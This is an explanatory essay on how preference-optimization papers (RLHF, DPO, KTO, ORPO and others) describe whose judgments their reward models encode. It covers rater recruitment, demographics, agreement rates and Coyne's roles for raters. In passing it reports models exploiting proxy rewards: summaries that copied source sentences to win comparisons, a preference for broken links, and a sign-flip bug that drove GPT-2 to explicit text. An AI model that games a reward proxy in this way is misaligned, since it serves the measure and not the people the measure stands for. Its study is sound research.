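# How preference-optimization papers describe whose values they optimize

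## How human ratings become a training target

Preference optimization is a family of methods that train AI models to produce outputs that people, or models standing in for people, have marked as better. Developers of chatbots and image generators use it after a first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a very large body of text or images. After that stage, a language model only predicts likely words. As Coyne notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), it tends to reproduce whatever patterns its training data contain, including harmful and biased ones. In preference optimization, raters judge a sample of outputs, an algorithm converts their judgments into a numerical target, and further training moves the model toward that target.

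The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, also called annotators, labelers, or crowdworkers in the literature, compare or rank outputs by some criterion, such as helpfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developers combine their answers. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate any output and express that prediction as a number. Finally, they train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

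### From comparisons to a reward

The usual rating task for language models is a pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert explains in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves. Some rating screens also let raters mark a tie or indicate how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

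The Bradley–Terry model turns these choices into numbers. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and chess ratings rest on the same formula with a different scale. It gives each response a reward r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Inverting the formula gives the reward gap that fits raters' choices, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) if they choose A with frequency p.

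A reward model extends this to responses that nobody has rated. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training data consist of triples: a prompt x, the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻. Fitting the model means making the sum of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

over all the triples as small as possible. A triple contributes little to the sum when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one, and a lot when the order is wrong. The triple has no entry for the person who made the choice. A thousand comparisons by one rater weigh exactly as much as one comparison each by a thousand raters.

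Fitting a single reward model to many raters' comparisons is harmless if all raters apply the same standard and differ only through slips of attention. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that standard practice roughly assumes this, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. When raters really do disagree, fitting a reward model acts as a voting rule that settles the disagreement. According to the survey, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any value, the rewards rank responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. The Borda count dates from the eighteenth century, and critics have long complained that it favors bland options that most people can accept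 over distinctive ones that divide opinion. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This discards the margin of victory and amounts to a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

### Training against the reward

With the reward model in hand, the developers train the main model to

maximize: average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

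Here π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities that π gives to responses have drifted from those of π₀, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty has two jobs. A reward model is reliable only for outputs resembling those it learned from, so training should not wander far from them, and without some restraint the model may collapse into giving one high-reward answer every time. The best possible solution has a simple form:

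π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A given difference in reward has a larger effect when β is smaller.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward, which comes out as β · log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so that term cancels. What remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

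−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

DPO training raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, relative to the starting model. It makes the largest corrections on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning, but it needs the same triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response that reward-model training uses, so the raters' choices matter just as much.

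*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same Bradley–Terry reward and drift penalty for diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. It also allows a pair's label to be a fraction between 0 and 1, pooled from several raters, instead of a single either-or judgment.

### How the rater pool sets the reward

Suppose two images, A and B, answer the same prompt, and raters come from two groups with different tastes. Members of group 1 prefer A 90% of the time. Members of group 2 prefer it only 20% of the time. A developer recruits a pool that is 80% group 1, and everyone makes the same number of comparisons. Image A then wins

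0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%

of them, and the reward gap in its favor is ln(0.76 / 0.24) = +1.15. Another developer's pool is 30% group 1. Now A wins 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, and the gap is ln(0.41 / 0.59) = −0.36. The images, the code and everybody's tastes are the same as before, yet the second developer's model learns to favor B. The switch comes when group 1 makes up three sevenths of the pool, about 43%.

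How far the model moves depends on β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with two possible outputs, the ideal trained model produces each in proportion to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer it. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. When β is 0.1, the formula raises p to the tenth power. The last column below applies this to the two images, assuming the starting model was equally likely to produce either.

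| Group 1's share of the pool | A's win rate | Reward gap (A minus B) | A's share of outputs after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 76% | +1.15 | 99.999% |
| about 43% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | 2.6% |
| 0% | 20% | −1.39 | 0.0001% |

In the pool that is 80% group 1, almost a quarter of the comparisons favored B, yet B almost disappears. With no drift penalty, it would disappear entirely, because pure reward maximization leaves only the majority's choice, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows. A real training run need not reach these theoretical end points, because its reward model has to serve many thousands of prompts at once. Slocum and colleagues concede that the exaggeration can help when disagreement is only noise, since it then works like a majority vote that cancels individual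 errors. They ran their experiments on an Anthropic dataset in which raters disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and they attribute much of that disagreement to chance. They also propose a modified objective with a separate control for diversity, which at one setting makes outputs proportional to preferences. In the example, A would then make up 76% of the first developer's images and 41% of the second's, so the mix would still depend on the pool.

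The example makes a reversal possible by assuming that the two groups disagree about which image is better. If group 2 had preferred A 60% of the time, A would have come out ahead in every possible pool, and recruitment would have changed only the size of its lead. The choice of raters can therefore reverse a reward, but how often it does depends on how much real groups of raters differ on what they rate.

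No one can work out the makeup of the rater pool from the reward. A win rate of 76% could come from the 80/20 mixture or from a uniform pool in which each rater picks A about three times in four, and the triples would look the same. More comparisons from the same pool would make the 76% estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether it holds for anyone else. Halpern and colleagues write that a reward model must generalize from the sampled raters to a broader population of users, as well as to new prompts and new responses.

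### What an average score leaves out

Image researchers also use an older kind of target, based on ratings of single images. Raters score each image, often from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the scores. A model called an aesthetic predictor learns to predict this average from the image alone, without a text prompt. A general-purpose vision model first converts the image into a list of numbers, its features, and the predictor f maps those features to a score. Researchers usually fit f by regression, minimizing the squared error, Σ (f(features) − average score)², over all the rated images. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) audits one such model, the LAION predictor.

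The makeup of the rater pool matters here in much the same way. If group 1 gives an image 8 and group 2 gives it 3, a pool that is 80% group 1 produces an average of 7, and one that is 30% group 1 produces 4.5. Averaging also discards information about disagreement. An image that gets 1 from half its raters and 10 from the other half averages 5.5, as does an image that gets 5 from half and 6 from the other half. The variance of the scores, a measure of their spread, is 20.25 for the first image and 0.25 for the second, but the predictor has the same target for both, so it cannot learn to distinguish images that divide raters from images that all raters find mediocre.

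Real images show milder versions of this. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) collected about 255,000 photographs and their scores from an online photography contest. One entry, for a contest with the theme "Faceless", averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, which the paper calls very high. The comments suggested that the scores varied because many voters found the photo funny and others may have found it rude. Among images with similar averages, those with widely spread scores were more often unconventional in technique or subject. Murray and colleagues therefore published the full distribution of votes for each image. The image-rating model in *NIMA* (2017) learns to predict the whole distribution, whereas most earlier methods predicted only the average. The distribution shows that voters disagreed, but not who gave the 1s and who gave the 10s.

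### Where a reader could learn who the raters were

The reward carries no record of the pool, so a reader has to look for one in what researchers and companies publish. A dataset paper, whose main contribution is a collection of ratings, is a good place to look, because the researchers who wrote it hired the raters or chose the website that the ratings came from. Murray and colleagues name the contest site, dpchallenge.com, give the number of votes per image, from 78 to 549, and describe the voters as "hundreds of amateur and professional photographers with a practiced eye". A reader learns from this that the scores reflect the taste of photography enthusiasts, but not where they lived or how old they were.

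Researchers who introduce a training method often use ratings that someone else collected, as Rafailov and colleagues did for their summarization and dialogue experiments. Researchers who do this can pass on what the dataset's creators documented, but they usually have no independent knowledge of the raters.

Companies know far more about the people they pay, and what they disclose appears mainly in the report, often called a system card, that accompanies a new model. In a passage of the Claude Opus 4.8 card reproduced by the website ConductAtlas, Anthropic says it finds workers through data work platforms for "preference selection" and other tasks, and commits to fair pay and safe working conditions. The passage covers how the workers are treated but doesn't give enough detail to tell whose preferences they are. Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 5 has a section on crowd workers that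 takes up no more than a page.

Much of the rest stays private. Labs and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions for raters, which Lambert says outsiders normally never see. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT in 2022 but later deleted them; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it. Contracts also often restrict companies from publishing the data. Very few open models come with both their human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and Lambert's best examples are Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously.

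Even a complete description of the pool would not settle whose judgment the number should represent. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters, and each gives the 76% in the example a different meaning. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time for. If the designers prefer A, then the raters who chose B made mistakes, and the designers may overrule them. Under "evidence", raters inform the designers about a fact or about what a community likes. In the second case, 76% is an estimate, and a poor one if the pool was lopsided. Under "authority", raters decide on behalf of a population. The 76% is then closer to an election result, and it binds the designers only if the pool was a random or representative sample. Coyne finds all three roles in the RLHF literature, where papers generally don't defend their choice of role or even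 indicate that there was a choice.

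## Papers that aim at the researchers' judgment or at the raters' own

The papers that brought RLHF to large language models appeared between 2019 and 2022, years before Coyne distinguished extension, evidence and authority, but the researchers still had to decide what role raters would play. OpenAI's researchers hired raters to apply a standard the researchers had set, while Anthropic's left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless" largely to the raters. Both teams explained their choice and published details of recruitment, instructions and agreement rates, so readers can compare their explanations with what they did.

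### Raters as stand-ins for the researchers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, in either a happy or a vividly descriptive style, and two involved summarizing Reddit posts or news articles. Freelance raters working through the data-labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs at a time. The researchers conveyed their standard through written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had labeled themselves. Scale taught the task to a few trusted raters, collected examples they agreed on, and mixed these into the freelancers' work as a hidden test, dropping those who did badly.

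The instructions contained the researchers' own value judgments. For the happy continuations, raters had to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its mood was cheerful. A coding error showed that the reward reflected this rule. The error reversed the sign of the reward but left the text fluent, and the model learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening.

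The summaries had a different problem. Raters preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, yet the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. They concluded that the raters had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. This conclusion assumes that the researchers' standard was the right one. If the goal had been to satisfy the raters' preferences, winning 96% of the Reddit comparisons would have counted as a success.

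Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to get raters to judge summaries as the researchers would. They define the task as producing short summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired raters because they couldn't do all the comparisons themselves. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on raters' performance and kept measuring how often raters agreed with the researchers. Raters eventually made the same choice as a researcher 77% of the time, about as often as two researchers made the same choice (73%).

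Stiennon and colleagues write that what makes a good summary is fairly easy to settle, but that people may disagree about the right behavior in more complex tasks. For those tasks, they say, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and developers should involve people from the groups the technology affects, both in defining good behavior and as raters.

### The people behind InstructGPT

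In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models trained to carry out whatever users asked, including requests on controversial and sensitive subjects. In the section "Who are we aligning to?", they note that papers often refer to "human preferences" or "human values", then describe a much narrower set of preferences.

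Ouyang and colleagues describe several groups whose preferences influenced their model. The raters, who produced the data, were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they disagreed with one another on many examples. The researchers write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a chat room. OpenAI's customers also had an influence, because most of the prompts came from people using its models through its web interface. What these customers wanted could conflict with what their own users wanted, since a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. The customers also did not represent everyone whom language models affect. OpenAI had admitted most of them from a waitlist that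 began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing platform Upwork. Candidates went through a screening process with four parts:

- They flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured agreement with their own flags.
- They ranked model outputs, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
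- They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and a grade of 6 on the written responses, and made the final selection subjectively. They included the self-assessment because they wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content for many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria.

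Most comparisons had only one rater each, to save money. Where more than one rater judged a comparison, they agreed 72.6% of the time. A second set of raters, from the same vendors but not screened, contributed no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the training raters into five groups and fitted reward models to four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The reward models therefore generalized well to other raters from the same vendors. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and say broader groups of users need more study.

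The appendix has a voluntary, anonymous survey, which 19 raters answered.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Nationality | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17%; Albanian, Brazilian, Canadian, Colombian, Indian, Uruguayan and Zimbabwean 5% each |
| Ethnicity | Southeast Asian 52.6%, white 31.6%, Latinx 15.8%, Black 10.5%, East Asian 5.3% |
| Gender | Male 50.0%, female 44.4%, nonbinary or other 5.6% |
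| Age | About 74% under 35, 21% between 35 and 54, 5% between 55 and 64 |
| Education | High school 10.5%, undergraduate degree 52.6%, master's degree 36.8% |

These percentages represent very few people. The 22% who were Filipino were apparently four raters, and about half the team did not answer. The researchers' summary that raters mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia fits the answers on ethnicity better than those on nationality. Filipinos and Americans together made up only 39% of respondents, and Bangladeshis, who are South Asian, were as numerous as Filipinos. Nearly nine in ten respondents had a degree. The published demographic questions don't cover religion or politics, either of which could affect judgments about sensitive speech.

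The best argument for using raters as stand-ins for the developers is that it keeps responsibility clear. Coyne argues that if raters only extend the developers' judgment, the developers remain fully responsible for what the model does. Someone who objects to the model's behavior knows whose standard to challenge, and the developers can't blame the raters' preferences. The developers can also correct mistakes, as OpenAI did after the copying episode. Coyne adds that a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people, particularly in matters of style. The drawback is that a few designers decide for many users, which Coyne says risks elitism and paternalism.

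### Raters who interpret the terms themselves

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which takes a different approach. They say they wanted to test training techniques, not prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean. For the most part, they write, "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

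Raters held open-ended conversations with a model and saw two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response. Most raters came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where Anthropic recruited US-based workers with a "Master" qualification. The researchers reviewed the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had supplied roughly 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They guessed that people who write well and raise interesting subjects are also better judges of responses. They banned a few workers for very poor data but removed nobody for disagreeing.

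Bai and colleagues considered the usual quality check, testing raters against "gold" labels prepared by researchers, but open-ended conversations made it unreliable. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because their responses were harder to choose between. Filtering raters by agreement could have removed some of the most ambitious contributors.

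The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement, which they call poor. The table below shows this alongside the OpenAI figures. Guessing produces 50% agreement with two options and 25% with four, so the last column adjusts for chance using (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

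| Paper and task | Who agrees with whom | Agreement | Chance | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | Researcher and rater | 44% | 25% | 25% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 62% | 25% | 49% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and rater | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Same task | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | Researcher and rater | 77% | 50% | 54% |
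| Same task | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 46% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, many tasks | Two training raters | 72.6% | about 50% | 45% |
| Bai and colleagues, conversations | Researcher and rater | 63% | 50% | 26% |

The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and InstructGPT's raters could also declare ties. The main text of Ziegler and colleagues gives 38% and 46% as the rates of agreement with researchers, but their appendix gives the same numbers as agreement among raters; the table follows the appendix. Anthropic's raters disagreed with researchers about as often as Scale's had on the happy continuations in 2019. OpenAI regarded poor data quality as the main limit on its experiments and reorganized its rating process, while Anthropic accepted the disagreement and trained on the data. The researchers disagreed with more than a third of Anthropic's labels in that sample. Those labels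 were wrong if the researchers' judgment is the standard, but if the raters' judgment is the standard, they show how much the researchers would have changed by imposing their own.

Anthropic also surveyed its raters. Of those who answered, 28 were "select" workers, who received high-priority tasks. Nineteen of them were white, three were Asian, one was Black and one was Hispanic, and none was 55 or older. Among 115 other workers, 82% were white and about 16% were 55 or older. In one sample response, a researcher asked the model whether two men should be allowed to marry, and it cited American law and polling. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because US-based workers trained it in English.

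One reason to let raters interpret the terms is that they may know things the researchers don't. This argument is most convincing for helpfulness. Anthropic's raters wrote the requests, so they knew what they had wanted and whether they got it, while InstructGPT's raters had to guess what a customer had wanted. Coyne draws a second, statistical argument from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each rater independently answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 65% of the time, rising to 75% with 11 raters and 98% with 101.

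Each of Anthropic's raters held a separate conversation, so their judgments could be pooled only when the reward model was trained on all of them. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters did, as would be expected if individual mistakes had partly cancelled out. But most of the data came from just 20 or so people, and errors cancel only when raters make different ones. Anthropic's raters often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, and adding more raters with the same habit would have strengthened that preference.

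Researchers can also narrow the question and still leave the answer to raters. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether a response broke specific rules, such as those against making threatening statements or offering financial advice. Coyne counts this as evidence, because whether a response gives financial advice looks like a factual matter. That is right about applying the rules but leaves out who chose them. When analyzing Constitutional AI, a method in which a model applies written principles in place of raters, Coyne counts choosing the principles as extension. By the same reasoning, the developers decide to have a rule against financial advice, and raters only report violations.

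OpenAssistant, an open dataset from 2023, relied on volunteers and surveyed its contributors. No employer selects volunteers for agreement, but only people with the time and interest join.

### What each role demands

The roles matter in practice because each calls for a different rating process. Coyne notes that raters who supply evidence about facts usually need relevant knowledge. To get evidence about a community's views, developers need either raters who are good at detecting those views or a pool of raters that represents the community.

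Authority doesn't depend on being right. A single rater has none, but Coyne thinks a representative group could acquire it as a "mini-legislature", provided the developers agree to accept its decisions. The developers may still choose the questions and the voting rule, much as a government can set up an independent agency and then leave it alone.

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
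|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too much | People with relevant knowledge | A representative pool, or people sensitive to the community's views | A random or representative pool |
| Instructing them | Ask which response best fits company policy | Ask whether a claim is true, given what the rater knows | Ask whether most people would find a response offensive | Ask whether the system should be able to produce the response |
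| Validating labels | Designers' gold labels, or agreement among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither check | Neither check |
| Combining labels | A yes-or-no result is usually enough | A yes-or-no result is usually enough | Keep the percentage on each side | Depends on a moral argument about fairness; majority rule is one starting point |

Checking raters against one another makes sense only if there is a single answer they should all reach. Raters who are a representative sample of a divided population should disagree, and a developer who trains them until they agree loses the information about how that population is divided.

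Evidence and authority can go together. People may respect a jury's verdict, for example, both because it tends to be right and because of how the jurors were chosen. Authority is incompatible with extension, since selecting raters for agreement with the designers removes the independence that authority requires. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers themselves aim to follow the facts or a community's standards, in which case they can choose raters who are good at identifying them.

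Coyne classes the three OpenAI papers as extension, the Anthropic and DeepMind papers as evidence, and other proposals, such as jury learning, as authority. Jury learning lets a developer choose whose labels count. Extension fits the two early OpenAI papers well. It fits InstructGPT less well. Coyne quotes only the part of the passage about the researchers' preferences, but the passage also names raters and customers. During training, raters were also supposed to work out what the customer had meant, which is closer to evidence about someone else's wishes.

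Coyne argues that the role developers should give raters depends on the question being asked. Raters should supply evidence about factual matters, such as the correct dose of a medicine, and about community standards when the answer depends on them, as with whether song lyrics are offensive. The company can decide a chatbot's tone, but raters should have authority over whether it takes a position on a political controversy, because that decision affects a public that reasonably disagrees. Coyne therefore recommends separate rating processes for separate qualities. Anthropic's split between helpfulness and harmlessness was a modest step in this direction. Coyne doesn't say how much weight each result should get when they conflict, but points out that a single combined reward also contains such weights without stating them.

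### Do Coyne's charges hold?

Coyne describes three failures that come from confusing the roles. *Self-defeat* occurs when one part of the process works against another, for example when developers want to learn community standards but remove raters who disagree with them. *Fragmentation* occurs when vague instructions lead some raters to try to follow company policy, others to try to find the objective truth, and others to give a personal verdict. *Misattribution* occurs when developers publicly describe the process differently from how it works. Coyne finds this especially troubling because developers could seem to share responsibility with experts or the public while keeping control.

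Coyne thinks the screening of InstructGPT's raters was slightly self-defeating. The OpenAI researchers wanted raters to extend the researchers' own judgment, yet they tested candidates' ability to flag sensitive speech and asked which groups' sensitivities they could recognize, as if looking for independent evidence. The objection to the test is weak, because Ouyang and colleagues had labeled the material themselves and scored candidates by agreement with those labels, which is exactly what raters need in order to extend the researchers' judgment. The self-assessment does look beyond the researchers' views, but it may fall under Coyne's own exception. If the researchers wanted the model to respect what various groups find offensive, recruiting people who could tell them was consistent with that aim.

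The two parts of the screening conflict. Someone who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would lose points on the flagging test for the ability the self-assessment was meant to find. The cutoff was soft and the final choice subjective, so the effect may have been small. The instructions contain a more serious inconsistency, which Coyne doesn't raise. When labeling training data, raters had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had postponed the difficult question of when a model should refuse a request, so the training labels followed a provisional policy that differed from their considered view.

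Coyne argues that Anthropic's approach was self-defeating, citing a channel on the workplace chat service Slack where researchers discussed difficult cases with raters. Coyne says this diluted the raters' independent judgment, but allows that it may have been necessary in practice. The published instructions support a stronger charge than Coyne makes. Bai and colleagues told raters on the helpfulness task that the assistant should always be polite and friendly, politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and be humble about what it knows. They illustrated these instructions with sample responses and a verdict on each. In a later Slack message, they suggested treating confident factual errors about important matters as harmful.

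Some of this guidance is compatible with treating the ratings as evidence. Raters need to know that the assistant cannot browse the internet, and a request to reward honesty clarifies what they are judging. Rules about politeness and refusal go further because they settle part of what "helpful" means, so the charge holds for those points. But the researchers' standard did not necessarily replace the raters', since agreement was 63%, which evidently left a good deal of independent judgment or error.

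Coyne's main example of fragmentation is an instruction to InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that a rater reading this would not know whether to apply company policy, a personal view or community standards. But the sentence comes from the instructions for the final evaluations, so it didn't govern the training labels. The researchers also follow it with a definition of each term, lists of examples and rules for trade-offs. For instance, in high-stakes areas such as medical advice, raters were not to favor a more helpful output if it was slightly less truthful. In the appendix survey, all 19 respondents agreed that it was clear what they were supposed to do, and 57.9% strongly agreed.

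That survey can't settle the matter, because the respondents were answering their employer, about half the team is missing from it, and people can find instructions clear while reading them differently. Coyne suggests that raters might be unable to put the confusion into words. The instructions may also add to the confusion, since they told raters to decide borderline cases by asking which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That brings personal taste into a process built around the researchers' standard.

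Coyne also suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters in this literature so often disagree. But the OpenAI researchers who judged summaries in 2020 agreed only 73% of the time, even though they had written the standard they were applying. InstructGPT's raters agreed about as often on a wider range of tasks. Many pairs of outputs are close in quality. Confusion about roles may add to the disagreement, but it isn't needed to explain these rates.

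Anthropic's raters are more likely to have applied different standards when judging harmlessness than when judging helpfulness. A rater who has asked for help with an email can judge the answer as the person who needs it, and the detailed instructions encourage this with a question about whether a response was a reasonable attempt to "help me". A rater choosing the more harmful of two responses has no such role to judge from. One might think of the law, another of what would offend a friend, and a third of what Anthropic would want to prevent. Bai and colleagues don't report agreement separately for the two tasks, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

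InstructGPT is hard to accuse of misattribution, because it states in its introduction that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly raters and researchers, and explains how in its later discussion. Its abstract refers to aligning models with "user intent" and "human intent", which sounds broader than 40 contractors and a research team, but a reader of the whole paper would not think that the public had been consulted.

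The charge has more force against Anthropic's paper. One of its headings credits "alignment with human values" with many benefits, although the values came from a mostly white, US-based pool. The first page of the introduction states that raters interpreted the terms as they saw fit, but the guidance on politeness, humility and refusal is in an appendix. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, repeats only that a crowdworker labeled the response "deemed more helpful or harmless". Still, Bai and colleagues published the instructions and the demographics, and they qualified their claim with "for the most part". They also did not cite the raters' freedom as a reason to disclaim responsibility for the model. The fault is in the emphasis, because readers who stop at the introduction will think the raters had more control over the standard than they did.

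## Papers that take the preference data as given

Anthropic published its raters' comparisons, and researchers elsewhere began using them to test new training methods. Researchers who reuse such data may never deal with a rater. When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they remarked that in practice one would rather reuse public preference datasets than generate responses and gather new judgments.

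### Four methods and their raters

Three well-known methods followed DPO and, like it, train on ratings without a separate reward model. One is IPO (identity preference optimization), which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to avoid the Bradley–Terry assumption that one reward per response can replace people's pairwise choices. IPO maximizes the chance that a person prefers the model's response to a comparison response, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

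*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs only a label of good or bad for each response. Its loss function draws on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes against a reference point and are more sensitive to losses than to gains.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, merge preference training with the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good responses. They minimize

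imitation loss − λ · log σ( log[ odds(y⁺) / odds(y⁻) ] ),

where the odds of a response are P / (1 − P), P is the model's length-adjusted probability of writing it, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO needs no frozen copy of the starting model, which saves memory.

| Method paper | Preference data | Words for the people behind the data | Training raters described? | Stated limitation about whose preferences | Who or what judged the results |
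|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Rafailov and colleagues | OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons; Anthropic's dialogues; film-review pairs labeled by a sentiment classifier | "human labelers" | No | None | GPT-4, checked by volunteers on the summaries; the classifier on the reviews |
| IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues | Invented examples with two to four options | "human raters", "humans" | No real raters | None | No judge; the researchers compared probabilities |
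| KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues | Anthropic's dialogues; SHP; OpenAssistant; UltraFeedback | "humans" | No | Yes | GPT-4; workers at an annotation service; tests with fixed answers |
| ORPO, Hong and colleagues | Anthropic's dialogues; UltraFeedback | "human values", "human preferences" | No | None | GPT-4; a reward model trained on the same data |

Rafailov and colleagues describe the people who checked their results in far more detail than the people whose judgments they trained on. The paper lists the 25 volunteer checkers by name. They were Stanford students, recent graduates and visitors, mostly in computer science. They compared summaries from a model trained with DPO with summaries from a model trained on the same ratings with standard reinforcement learning. Two volunteers agreed with each other on this comparison 65% of the time.

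These volunteers, a small group of mostly computer scientists, also influenced which prompt the researchers used when GPT-4 judged the summaries. When the researchers asked GPT-4 which summary better covered the important points, it chose DPO's 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time, which was closer to the second result, so the researchers used the second prompt for their main results.

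KTO is the exception in the fifth column. In their closing impact statement, Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the datasets they used, including Anthropic's, SHP and OpenAssistant, contain the preferences of groups that do not represent the broader population, so people outside those groups may benefit less from the resulting models. They add that KTO settles contradictory feedback in favor of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness, and that wide use of such models could make people's preferences more alike. Ethayarajh had helped create SHP, which may have made the raters harder to overlook.

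### When a model supplies the ratings

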